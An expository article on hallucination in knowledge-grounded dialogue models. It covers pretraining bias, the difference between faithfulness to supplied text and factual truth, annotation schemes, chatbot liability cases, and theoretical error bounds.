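# Hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue models: pretraining bias and unfaithfulness to supplied text

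## How a dialogue model answers from a supplied text

A knowledge-grounded dialogue model is a language model that receives a text along with the conversation and should draw the content of its replies from it. The text can be a sentence from Wikipedia, a bank's help page or a file a user has uploaded. Chat assistants that search the web before replying work this way, and so do many customer-service bots. Their best-known fault is hallucination, a fluent reply with content that the evidence does not support. "Evidence" can mean the supplied text or the state of the world. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) treats these as two separate tests, since a reply can add something true that the supplied text lacks.

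The supplied text is never the model's only source. Its developers trained it on trillions of words of other text before turning it into a chat system, and what it learned then can appear in any later conversation.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it produces a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a fragment of one). The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

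$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To write, the program picks a next word according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the model assigns high probability to the documents in a very large collection called the pretraining corpus. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat this as density estimation, meaning that the model approximates the distribution the corpus came from. They argue that errors arise from fitting this distribution and not from predicting one word at a time, since any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions. What the model can state after pretraining without a supplied text is its memorized knowledge, often called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the parameters.

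Few developers publish their corpora. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a full breakdown for its Olmo 3 models. Of the corpus's 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% come from web pages and 13.6% from academic PDFs, and most of the rest are code and mathematics. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04%.

Fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller set of examples, which here are conversations with a reply for the model to imitate. The instruction set for Olmo 3 holds about 2.15 million examples, according to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that all training after the pretraining stages, including reinforcement learning, amounts to 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number in the main pretraining run. Fine-tuning has more influence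 than its volume suggests, because it comes last and its examples resemble the output the model will later have to produce.

A retriever finds the text to supply to the model. The retriever in *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) scores articles by the words they share with the latest turns of the conversation, giving uncommon words more weight. Many later retrievers compare learned numerical representations of the question and the passage, so they can match the two even when they share few words.

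### Where the content of a reply comes from

In the notation of Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, the conversation so far is a history $H=(u_1,\dots,u_{n-1})$ and the supplied text is $K$. The model's task is to produce the next reply $u$. If $u$ consists of the words $w_1,\dots,w_T$, then

$$P(u\mid H,K)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},H,K)$$

A dialogue model answers from a supplied text by the same next-word prediction as before, with the text added to its input. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue a string made of the supplied text $K$ and at most three earlier utterances. Both $K$ and what the model learned in earlier training affect the probabilities of the words that follow, and nothing in this setup restricts the model to $K$.

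*A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the process as a causal graph in which $H$ affects the reply in two ways. It is a direct input to the generator, and it also determines which text the retriever selects. A misread question can therefore spoil the reply before generation begins, because the retriever may select the wrong text.

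The content of $u$ can come from four places: the supplied text $K$, the conversation so far $H$, patterns learned in fine-tuning, and memorized knowledge. *FAITHDIAL* includes an exchange about surfing, taken from the Wizard of Wikipedia collection, that illustrates each. One person would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the other surfs. The partner, a crowdworker playing an expert, has a one-sentence definition of surfing as the supplied text. The worker professes to love surfing, calls riding "the forward face of a moving wave" exhilarating, and asks about sharks nearby. The wave phrase comes from $K$ and the sharks come from $H$. The love of surfing is in neither, and a model fine-tuned on many such replies will learn that experts in these conversations have hobbies. A turn later, the supplied sentence places good surfing waves mainly in the ocean, and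 the worker writes "the Pacific ocean". The worker added "Pacific" from their own knowledge, and a model that added it unprompted would most likely be drawing on memorized knowledge.

Training does nothing to keep these apart. The standard objective is to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},H,K)$$

where the $w_t$ are now the words of the human's reply. The loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the word the human wrote, whether by copying from $K$, echoing $H$ or recalling something from pretraining. If the human wrote "Pacific", the model does better by predicting "Pacific", and $K$ is no help in doing so.

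Dinan and colleagues went a little further in one of their models. They added a second term, weighted by $\lambda$, that penalized the model for selecting a different sentence from the one the human expert had picked:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{knowledge}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the loss on the reply. Training therefore included a label for the sentence behind each reply, but not for the individual words. In another variant, they hid the supplied text during a fraction of training, which they called knowledge dropout. This made the generator more robust to a badly chosen sentence, but it also trained the model to produce the expert's reply without the text.

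To decide whether $K$ supports $u$, we need the notion of entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. "Lakes and rivers can have surfing waves" entails "surfing waves are not confined to the ocean", but it does not entail "most surfing waves are in the Pacific". Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues base their formal definition of a faithful reply on entailment.

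A statement can be entailed by the supplied text and still be false. In *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) print a fact sheet that dates the film *Inception* to 2009, and a conversation in which a worker repeats that year. The sheet entails the worker's statement, but the film came out in 2010.

### Pretraining bias

Pretraining bias, in the statistical sense, is any skew in the corpus that shapes what the model produces. This is broader than social prejudice, which is what "bias" in a language model often means. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the word for social and topical slants in the training data, and cites models that answer Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne. The ravioli answer is an example of statistical bias, since Western foods presumably appear in that context in the corpus more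 often than Arab ones.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) puts the skew in terms of counts. Let $c_j(k)$ be the number of times that item $k$ occurs in the corpus together with $t_j$. The share of $k$'s pairings that go to $t_j$ is

$$\pi(t_j\mid k)=\frac{c_j(k)}{\sum_i c_i(k)}$$

Suppose a corpus mentions an actor 900 times alongside one film and 100 times alongside another. These shares, 0.9 and 0.1, act as the model's prior, the probabilities it starts from before the details of the prompt have any effect. If the prompt is about the second film, its details have to outweigh this prior.

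Four forms of skew matter for false or unsupported replies.

- Rare facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, may occur once in the whole corpus or not at all.
- Dominant pairings are associations so frequent that they crowd out a less frequent correct one. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) stresses that the relative strength of the competitors counts here, and not rarity alone, so a fairly common fact can still lose to a very common one.
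- Repeated falsehoods are errors and half-truths that many documents share, which a model fitted to those documents will tend to reproduce.
- Outdated claims were true when someone wrote them. The web pages in the Olmo 3 corpus run to the end of December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so an office that changed hands in between can have two current holders in the same corpus.

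How often a claim occurs in the pretraining corpus is partly an engineering decision. Of the 38.7 billion web documents that survived Ettinger and colleagues' first filters, 67% were exact duplicates. They removed those, ran two further passes for near-copies and repeated passages, and ended with 9.7 billion documents. They then deliberately put some repetition back, including up to seven copies of the text that their quality classifier scored highest. This kind of deduplication looks for matching strings, so it should not remove a false claim that a thousand sites have each put in their own words.

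### Three collections of human conversations

Much of the evidence about hallucination in this setting comes from three sets of conversations between paid crowdworkers, which researchers used both to fine-tune and to test models. Dziri, Milton and colleagues put the length of the supplied texts in these sets at about 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 for CMU-DoG and 300 for TopicalChat.

To build the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, Dinan and colleagues paired a "wizard", who could see retrieved Wikipedia passages, with a curious "apprentice", who could not. Before each reply, the wizard selected the one sentence most relevant to it, or an option for using no sentence. The researchers told wizards to present the text in a fun and engaging way rather than parrot it. The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics.

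CMU-DoG, collected by Zhou and colleagues, contains 4,112 conversations about 30 films. The researchers divided each film's Wikipedia article into four sections, one with basic facts and reviews and three with scenes from the plot, and moved the workers to a new section every few turns. In about half of the conversations, only one of the two workers could see the text. Workers with the text were told not to use any personal knowledge that it did not contain. When both workers had the text, they were also told to imagine that they had just watched the film and to show whether they liked it. These two instructions conflict, because a Wikipedia article does not contain the worker's own opinion of the film.

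TopicalChat had the loosest rules. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection, which was first released in 2019 and has about 11,000 conversations of at least 20 turns each. Workers were given Wikipedia introductions, "fun facts" from Reddit and, in most cases, a *Washington Post* article. Both partners had the same material in two of the four set-ups and partly different material in the other two. Workers marked the source of every message they sent, and could choose "Personal Knowledge". This label comes closer than anything else in the three collections to recording content from outside the text, but it applies only to whole messages.

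These designs were meant to produce lively, informed talk, and none made fidelity to the text the main goal. Dziri, Milton and colleagues later found unsupported content in more than 60% of the replies they sampled from each.

### Assistants with search and uploaded documents

A 2026 assistant that searches the web or reads an uploaded file still computes $P(u\mid H,K)$, and its reply can still draw on the same four sources. The main changes are in the supplied text $K$ and in how developers get the model to stick to it.

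The supplied text, $K$, is much longer now. Olmo 3, a modest model by current standards, accepts about 65,000 tokens at once. *MTRAG*, a benchmark from IBM Research (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), supplied five passages of up to 512 tokens each and ran a new search at every turn. Before each search, a language model rewrote questions such as "its address?" so that they made sense alone ("What is the address of Apple Inc?"). Even with this rewriting, the best retriever placed 89% of the relevant passages in its top five on the first turn and only 47% on later ones. In judging answers, *MTRAG* accepts support from earlier turns as well as from the passages, whereas Dziri, Milton and colleagues counted only the supplied text.

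The instruction to stay with the text has largely moved from the fine-tuning examples to the prompt. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), the successor benchmark, which adds the websites of banks and telecom companies, instructed each model to give a response "grounded in the provided documents" and to use a stock sentence if they held no answer. In 28% of the tasks, the documents answered the question only in part or not at all. Most of the models did worse on the unanswerable questions, though DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models often admitted to having no answer, which no model in the earlier benchmark had done well. A wizard in 2018 who found nothing useful could click "no sentence used" and keep chatting, whereas a bank's assistant has to decline. A poorly matched passage makes declining harder, since Yu and colleagues warn that irrelevant or surplus material in $K$ can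 trigger the model's memorized knowledge.

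## Unfaithful to the text and false about the world

A reply that contains memorized knowledge can be unfaithful, meaning that the supplied text does not support it, or factually incorrect, meaning that it describes the world wrongly. Pretraining bias is a property of the corpus and a possible cause of both errors, but a model can also make either error without it.

### One question and four outcomes

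George Harrison of the Beatles released *Wonderwall Music*, a film soundtrack, in 1968. *All Things Must Pass*, from 1970, is far more famous, and many people think of it as his first solo album. Suppose that someone asks a dialogue model for Harrison's first solo album, and that the retriever supplies one of two sentences:

- Text A: "George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*."
- Text B: "George Harrison's first solo album was *All Things Must Pass*."

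Text A is true and text B is false. The model can name either album, which gives four outcomes.

| Supplied text | Album named in the reply | Faithful? | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (true) | *Wonderwall Music* | yes | yes |
| B (false) | *All Things Must Pass* | yes | no |
| B (false) | *Wonderwall Music* | no | yes |
| A (true) | *All Things Must Pass* | no | no |

If we swap the text and keep the reply, its faithfulness changes and its truth does not.

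If the pretraining corpus mostly pairs "Harrison's first solo album" with *All Things Must Pass*, and the model follows this pairing, its reply will be false whether it is given text A or text B. The reply is unfaithful to text A but faithful to text B, so checking it against text B would not reveal the error. If the question is instead about Harrison's first album after the Beatles broke up, and the supplied text names no albums, the same pairing leads the model to answer *All Things Must Pass* again. This answer is correct, but the text does not support it. A single skew in the corpus can therefore produce both errors or either one alone.

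We can't infer pretraining bias from an unfaithful answer alone. A model that answers *All Things Must Pass* to text A may be following a skewed corpus, but it may also have learned a bad pattern in fine-tuning or confused something from earlier in the conversation.

### A formal definition of faithfulness

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues treat the supplied text as a set of statements $K=(k_1,\dots,k_j)$. A reply $u$ is faithful to $K$ if and only if

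$$\exists\,\Gamma\subseteq K,\quad \Gamma\neq\varnothing,\quad \Gamma\models u$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for entailment, so one or more statements in the text must entail the reply. The definition doesn't require $K$ to be true, so a reply that repeats text B counts as faithful.

Under the definition, a reply is faithful if some part of the text supports it, even if another part retracts the claim. Suppose someone reports in a document's summary that a drug works but admits in a footnote that the data are invented. A reply that the drug works would be faithful to this document. In classical logic, a self-contradictory text entails every statement, so every reply would be faithful to it. Presumably nobody intends this. One patch is to consider only internally consistent parts of the text, and to require that at least one of them entails the reply and none contradicts it.

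Much of what people say in conversation is also neither true nor false. No text can entail a question like "Have you ever watched people surf?", so the definition can only apply to the statements in a reply, and annotators need another way to handle the rest.

### Two labelling rules

Jorma Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki, in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote down two rules that researchers use for labelling answers, often without saying which one they mean. Their setting is trivia questions with a short reference answer $R$, which belongs to the answer key and which the model never sees. In a grounded conversation, the supplied text $K$ would take its place. Both rules break an answer $a$ into a set of individual claims, $C(a)$, and output 1 for a hallucination:

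$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=1\iff R\not\models c\ \text{ for some } c\in C(a)$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=1\iff R\models\neg c\ \text{ or }\ F(c),\ \text{ for some } c\in C(a)$$

The faithfulness rule, $y_{\text{faith}}$, labels an answer a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. The factual rule, $y_{\text{fact}}$, does so only if the reference contradicts a claim $c$ or if $F(c)$ holds, meaning that $c$ is specific (a date, a name, a number) and false.

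With text A as the reference, both rules accept "*Wonderwall Music*" and reject "*All Things Must Pass*". Both also reject "*Wonderwall Music*, from 1975", because the date is unsupported and wrong, and one bad detail is enough to reject the whole answer. Only the faithfulness rule labels "*Wonderwall Music*, a film soundtrack" a hallucination, because the added detail is true but isn't in text A. Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic raters applying the faithfulness rule often rejected answers that people had judged correct.

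The factual rule can label a true claim as a hallucination when the reference is false, because its first half, $R\models\neg c$, compares the claim with the reference and not with the world. This does no harm when the reference is true, since anything that contradicts a true text is false. But with text B as the reference, the rule labels any album the model names as a hallucination. "*Wonderwall Music*" is the true answer, but it contradicts text B because only one album can be the first. "*All Things Must Pass*" agrees with text B, but it is a specific false claim, so the second half of the rule applies.

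Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators to compare each answer with the reference first, and to consult other sources only if the reference did not settle the matter. An annotator following this procedure with text B would accept the false answer and reject the true one. I expect few such cases in a trivia benchmark with a well-checked answer key, but they will be more common when a dialogue model takes its text from the open web.

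To measure truth by itself, drop the comparison with the reference:

$$y_{\text{true}}(a)=1\iff F(c)\ \text{ for some } c\in C(a)$$

Under this rule, an annotator must judge truth against the world, regardless of what the supplied text contains. This rule and the faithfulness rule together distinguish all four rows of the table.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Many papers divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In the older sense, used in summarization research, both words describe how a reply relates to its source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. The addition can be true, like the remark about the film soundtrack.

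In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) use "extrinsic" for output with no grounding in the model's training data. They use "intrinsic" for any output that contradicts or goes beyond the input, including details the model invents because the text lacks them. Oddly, they cite the same source for their definitions as Valjakka and colleagues do, a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues.

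These two usages are incompatible. Suppose the supplied text describes Harrison's guitar playing and the model replies with the title of an album that never existed. This is extrinsic in the older sense, because the text doesn't mention albums, but intrinsic for Hajji and colleagues, because the reply goes beyond the text.

This confusion can lead readers to misread results. Hajji and colleagues tested methods for detecting intrinsic hallucination partly on SQuAD-v2, a set of reading questions, half of which cannot be answered from the accompanying passage. An invented answer to one of those questions is a standard extrinsic hallucination in the older sense. They report that methods that compare several sampled answers work well on extrinsic hallucinations but generally fail on intrinsic ones. A developer using the older definitions would conclude that these methods catch unsupported additions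 to a document, which is nearly the opposite of what the experiment found.

The training-data definition of extrinsic hallucination also fits badly with pretraining bias. If thousands of pages in the corpus call *All Things Must Pass* Harrison's first solo album, a model that repeats this is well grounded in its training data. Taken literally, the definition does not count this false answer as an extrinsic hallucination. Hajji and colleagues seem to have in mind a corpus that contains the right answer and no competing ones.

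They also object to distinguishing faithfulness from factuality, arguing that the distinction makes every factually correct output count as faithful. Their example is a text that dates the founding of Google to 2001 and a reply that gives 1998, which they describe as "factually correct but unfaithful". The third row of the table already covers this case. Their objection works against putting faithfulness and truth on a single scale, but not against assessing them separately.

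### True additions and personal remarks

Researchers disagree about whether a true statement should count as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't support it. They also disagree about whether to count remarks such as "I absolutely love to surf", which a crowdworker wrote in the Wizard of Wikipedia exchange on surfing.

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues count unsupported statements as hallucinations whether they are true or false. In their design, the person can bring up anything, but the bot must draw only on the supplied text. It should phrase the text naturally, ask questions, and admit when the text has no answer. They argue that a model trained on invented personas will go on to invent them, and that unfounded statements can harm people who rely on them. Another reason to count both kinds is that users usually can't tell a true addition from a made-up one, because both come in the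 same fluent prose. A statement can also be true of the crowdworker who wrote it and false of the model. The crowdworker may well love to surf, but a model that learns to produce the same sentence is making a false statement about itself.

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues have some evidence against defending personal remarks on the grounds that they make a conversation pleasant. Dinan and colleagues did ask their wizards to be engaging, but after workers rewrote the unfaithful replies for the later study, human judges found models trained on the rewritten conversations more engaging and more cooperative. Many of the rewritten replies still contained follow-up questions, or opinions that the text supported.

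The case for allowing true additions is stronger. Valjakka and colleagues point out that a claim's absence from a short reference is not evidence against it, although they accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a model summarizes or answers from retrieved documents. A model limited to what a single Wikipedia sentence entails can't explain an unfamiliar term or reassure a nervous surfer with a true fact about sharks.

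The reply that proponents of the strict rule recommend also breaks the rule. In the rewritten exchange, the bot says that it cannot surf because it is a virtual bot, and that it is sorry about the fear of sharks. The supplied text, a definition of surfing, entails neither statement. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues get around this with separate instructions that permit admissions of ignorance and expressions of sympathy. Since even the strict side exempts some unsupported statements, the dispute is over how many to exempt.

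The factual rule of Valjakka and colleagues uses a different criterion. "I love to surf" is probably too vague to count as a verifiable claim under it. A turn later, the same crowdworker mentions a "little hidden cove near me", which is a claim about a place and is false if a bot makes it.

True statements that go beyond the supplied text are unfaithful by definition, but whether they are a fault depends on what the operator has promised. A bank has checked its own help pages but not whatever else the model might say, so a rule against any additions suits its assistant. The same rule seems excessive for a chat about hobbies, though a bot that claims to have a hobby is still objectionable because the claim is false.

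### Five labels for a reply

Audits of dialogue data usually need one label for a whole reply. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues used a set of five labels, based on an earlier scheme named BEGIN. The examples here are invented, and all use text A.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailed | The text supports the reply, and the reply fits the conversation | "His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*." |
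| Hallucinated | The reply has no supported content | "I once sold him a guitar." |
| Partly hallucinated | The reply mixes supported and unsupported content | "It was *Wonderwall Music*. I play it every Sunday." |
| Generic | The reply is too empty to need support | "That's nice." |
| Uncooperative | The text supports the reply, but the reply ignores what the person wanted | Asked who played on the album: "*Wonderwall Music* was his first solo album." |

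In the surfing exchange, annotators marked the first reply, which mentions a love of surfing and defines a wave, as partly hallucinated. They marked the next reply, which mentions a hidden cove and the Pacific, as hallucinated, even though most of its words about the ocean come from the supplied text. Adding "Pacific" is enough to make that clause unsupported, and the rest of the reply has no support either.

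People can apply these labels fairly consistently. Three workers who labeled the same 500 replies reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The totals depend heavily on whether partial hallucinations count. In the sample from Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7% of replies were fully hallucinated and 42.3% partly, so the hallucination rate is either 20% or 62%. In CMU-DoG, a collection of film conversations, 61.4% were fully hallucinated and 5.1% partly. The two collections have similar rates when partial cases are included, but CMU-DoG's is far higher when they are not.

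None of the five labels records whether a reply is true. With text B, "*All Things Must Pass*" gets the label "entailed". The labels also don't separate a reply that contradicts the text from one that adds to it.

### Chatbots and their operators' own pages

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an often-cited case of a chatbot contradicting its operator. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but did not get the reduced fare.

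Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

The reply was false and contradicted Air Canada's own page. It is less clear that a language model hallucinated it. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. The chatbot may never have received the page as input, and its answer may have been a script that an employee got wrong.

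A German case from 2026 is better documented. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic. In April 2025, a visitor asked the clinic's chatbot whether its two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. When asked for their exact title, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that does not exist in Germany. Neither director had any specialist qualification. The clinic's website had never claimed that they did, though it had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors there.

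The clinic's chatbot added a false claim, whereas Air Canada's contradicted a page. According to the clinic, its contractor had trained the chatbot only on website texts and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false statements about the directors' qualifications. The underlying model may have associated cosmetic doctors with specialist titles, or it may have given the directors their colleagues' titles. The judgment doesn't establish the cause, and the clinic argued that nobody could determine it. The clinic's fix was to instruct the chatbot to answer neutrally on the subject and to filter out the German word for "specialist", which would block the false claim whatever its cause.

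The court held the clinic responsible. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) explains that accurate training material was no defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two rulings as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's site. The German ruling was still open to appeal in June 2026.

### Bixonimania

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). The condition supposedly came from the blue light of screens and caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. She made the hoax easy to spot by giving the lead author a name that translates as "the Lying Loser" and stating in the methods section that the whole paper was made up.

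Chatbots nevertheless presented the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot described it as a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalled that when she gave chatbots only symptoms, they suggested bixonimania late, after conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. Researchers also cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal later retracted.

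The public evidence does not establish whether the falsehood reached the chatbots through training or through search. Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to illustrate training, and she expected the pages to enter Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of developers' pretraining text. But she also told Scientific American that the systems take in real-time information from the internet, and that they picked up her blog posts "immediately". New pages normally take months to reach users through pretraining, so a quick uptake points to search. Several chatbots also gave corrected answers after *Nature* reported the hoax in April 2026, which points to search too, although their developers may have intervened.

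Models trained on later copies of the web could also have memorized the disease, so both routes may have played a part. We also can't tell from a product's name whether it searched. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, every major chatbot platform now advertises some way around the limits of static training data, but the chatbots are inconsistent about when they search. A better test would put the same question to one model with search on and off, and to another whose training data end before the first blog post. Osmanovic Thunström doesn't describe such a comparison.

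The type of error the chatbot made depends on where it got its answer. If it answered from memory with no supplied text, the reply was false, but there was no text for it to be unfaithful to. If it found a preprint through search, the preprint was the supplied text, and the reply may have been faithful to it. An excerpt that presented the disease without the admission would support the reply. The full paper includes the admission, but the reply would still count as faithful under the definition by Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, because some part of the paper supports it.

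The remedy also differs. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) argues that only training on curated data would reliably stop models from repeating falsehoods in their corpus. Further training on medical text would not be enough, it argues, because the model has already seen the false information. Curating the corpus would do little for a chatbot that finds the preprint through a search engine.

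## Facts that are rare, false or outdated in the pretraining corpus

A dialogue model with no supplied text answers closed-book, from memorized knowledge alone. A grounded model may do the same when its text lacks the answer. Its false statements can then come from facts the pretraining corpus barely mentions, falsehoods it repeats, or claims that have since gone out of date.

The theory is most developed for rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues proved that a model trained on an error-free corpus should still be expected to make errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

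### From recognizing valid text to writing it

The proof compares writing valid text with distinguishing valid text from errors. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into errors $\mathcal{E}$ (texts with at least one falsehood) and valid texts $\mathcal{V}$. The corpus is sampled from a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability, $p(\mathcal{E})=0$. Pretraining produces a model $\hat p$ that approximates $p$, and the model's error rate is $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$.

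The second task is a test that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of its texts come from $p$ and are valid, and half are errors picked uniformly from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can take this test: mark a text as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and as an error otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of texts that this rule gets wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|\hat p(\mathcal{T})-p(\mathcal{T})|$$

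where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts above the threshold.

The rule can err by accepting a false text or rejecting a valid one. Each false text makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes an accepted one with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so accepted false texts add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The rejected valid texts are those below the threshold. If their total probability under $p$ is $m$, they make up $m/2$ of the test, and the model puts at least $m-\delta$ of its own probability below the threshold. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this can go to valid texts, since there are $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must go to false texts.

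If a person's birthday never appeared in the corpus, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the rule rejects them all and misclassifies the valid half of the test. With $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}=1/2$ and $\delta=0$, the bound on the model's error rate is $1-1/364$, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

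The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives a group of texts and the group's true probability. It should be small after pretraining. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the training loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has $\delta=0$.

A model could avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting a random document from an error-free corpus. But pretraining rewards models for approximating $p$, the distribution behind the corpus, and both of these models approximate it poorly. A model that matched $p$ exactly would also be free of errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

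### The seen-once bound

To get a number out of this, we need to estimate how many facts the model had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues do so for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps. Their assumptions are quite strong:

- Each question $c$ has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
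- The corpus consists of $N$ examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know".
- The questions put to the model come from the same distribution as those in the corpus.

A question is a singleton if the corpus answers it exactly once. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of singletons, the singleton rate is $\mathrm{sr}=|\mathcal{S}|/N$. Let $\mathcal{E}_c$ be the set of wrong answers to $c$, and let $K$ be the size of the smallest such set. Whatever the training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

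$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The two corrections can lower this bound considerably. With 364 wrong dates per person, the first subtracts half a percentage point. The second subtracts almost 12 points if $N$ is a million, leaving a bound of less than 8%, but only 1.5 points if $N$ is 100 million, leaving 18%. Yes-or-no questions have a single wrong answer, so the first correction alone is 2, or 200 percentage points, and the bound is uninformative.

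The theorem also has an upper half. Some calibrated model achieves

$$\mathrm{err}\ \le\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_c|\mathcal{E}_c|+1}+\frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

which is very close to 20% in the birthday example when $N$ is 100 million. With that much data, 20% is therefore roughly the best that a calibrated model can do.

The bound uses the number of birthdays mentioned once to estimate how many are missing from the corpus altogether. It does not imply that models get the once-mentioned birthdays wrong, since a model may well have memorized those. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the share of once-seen items in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. If we remove one example at random from the corpus, the chance that it held the only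 answer to its question is exactly the singleton rate. A new question is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that the corpus lacks its answer is about the same.

The 20% is also a share of examples, not people. A celebrity whose birthday appears a thousand times counts as a thousand examples, and the theorem assumes that users ask about celebrities in the same proportion. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors.

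Correcting every falsehood in the corpus would not lower the bound, because the proof already assumes that there are none. Rarity and falsehood are therefore separate causes of error. The bound is uninformative about country capitals, which all appear many times. It also doesn't explain why models invent academic references, since most publications are mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models do this because neural networks are a poor way to store a list of titles.

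Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling the singleton rate. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one only, on 10,000 film records. As the share of records that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of about a half can still fit the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because calibration also got worse as singletons increased.

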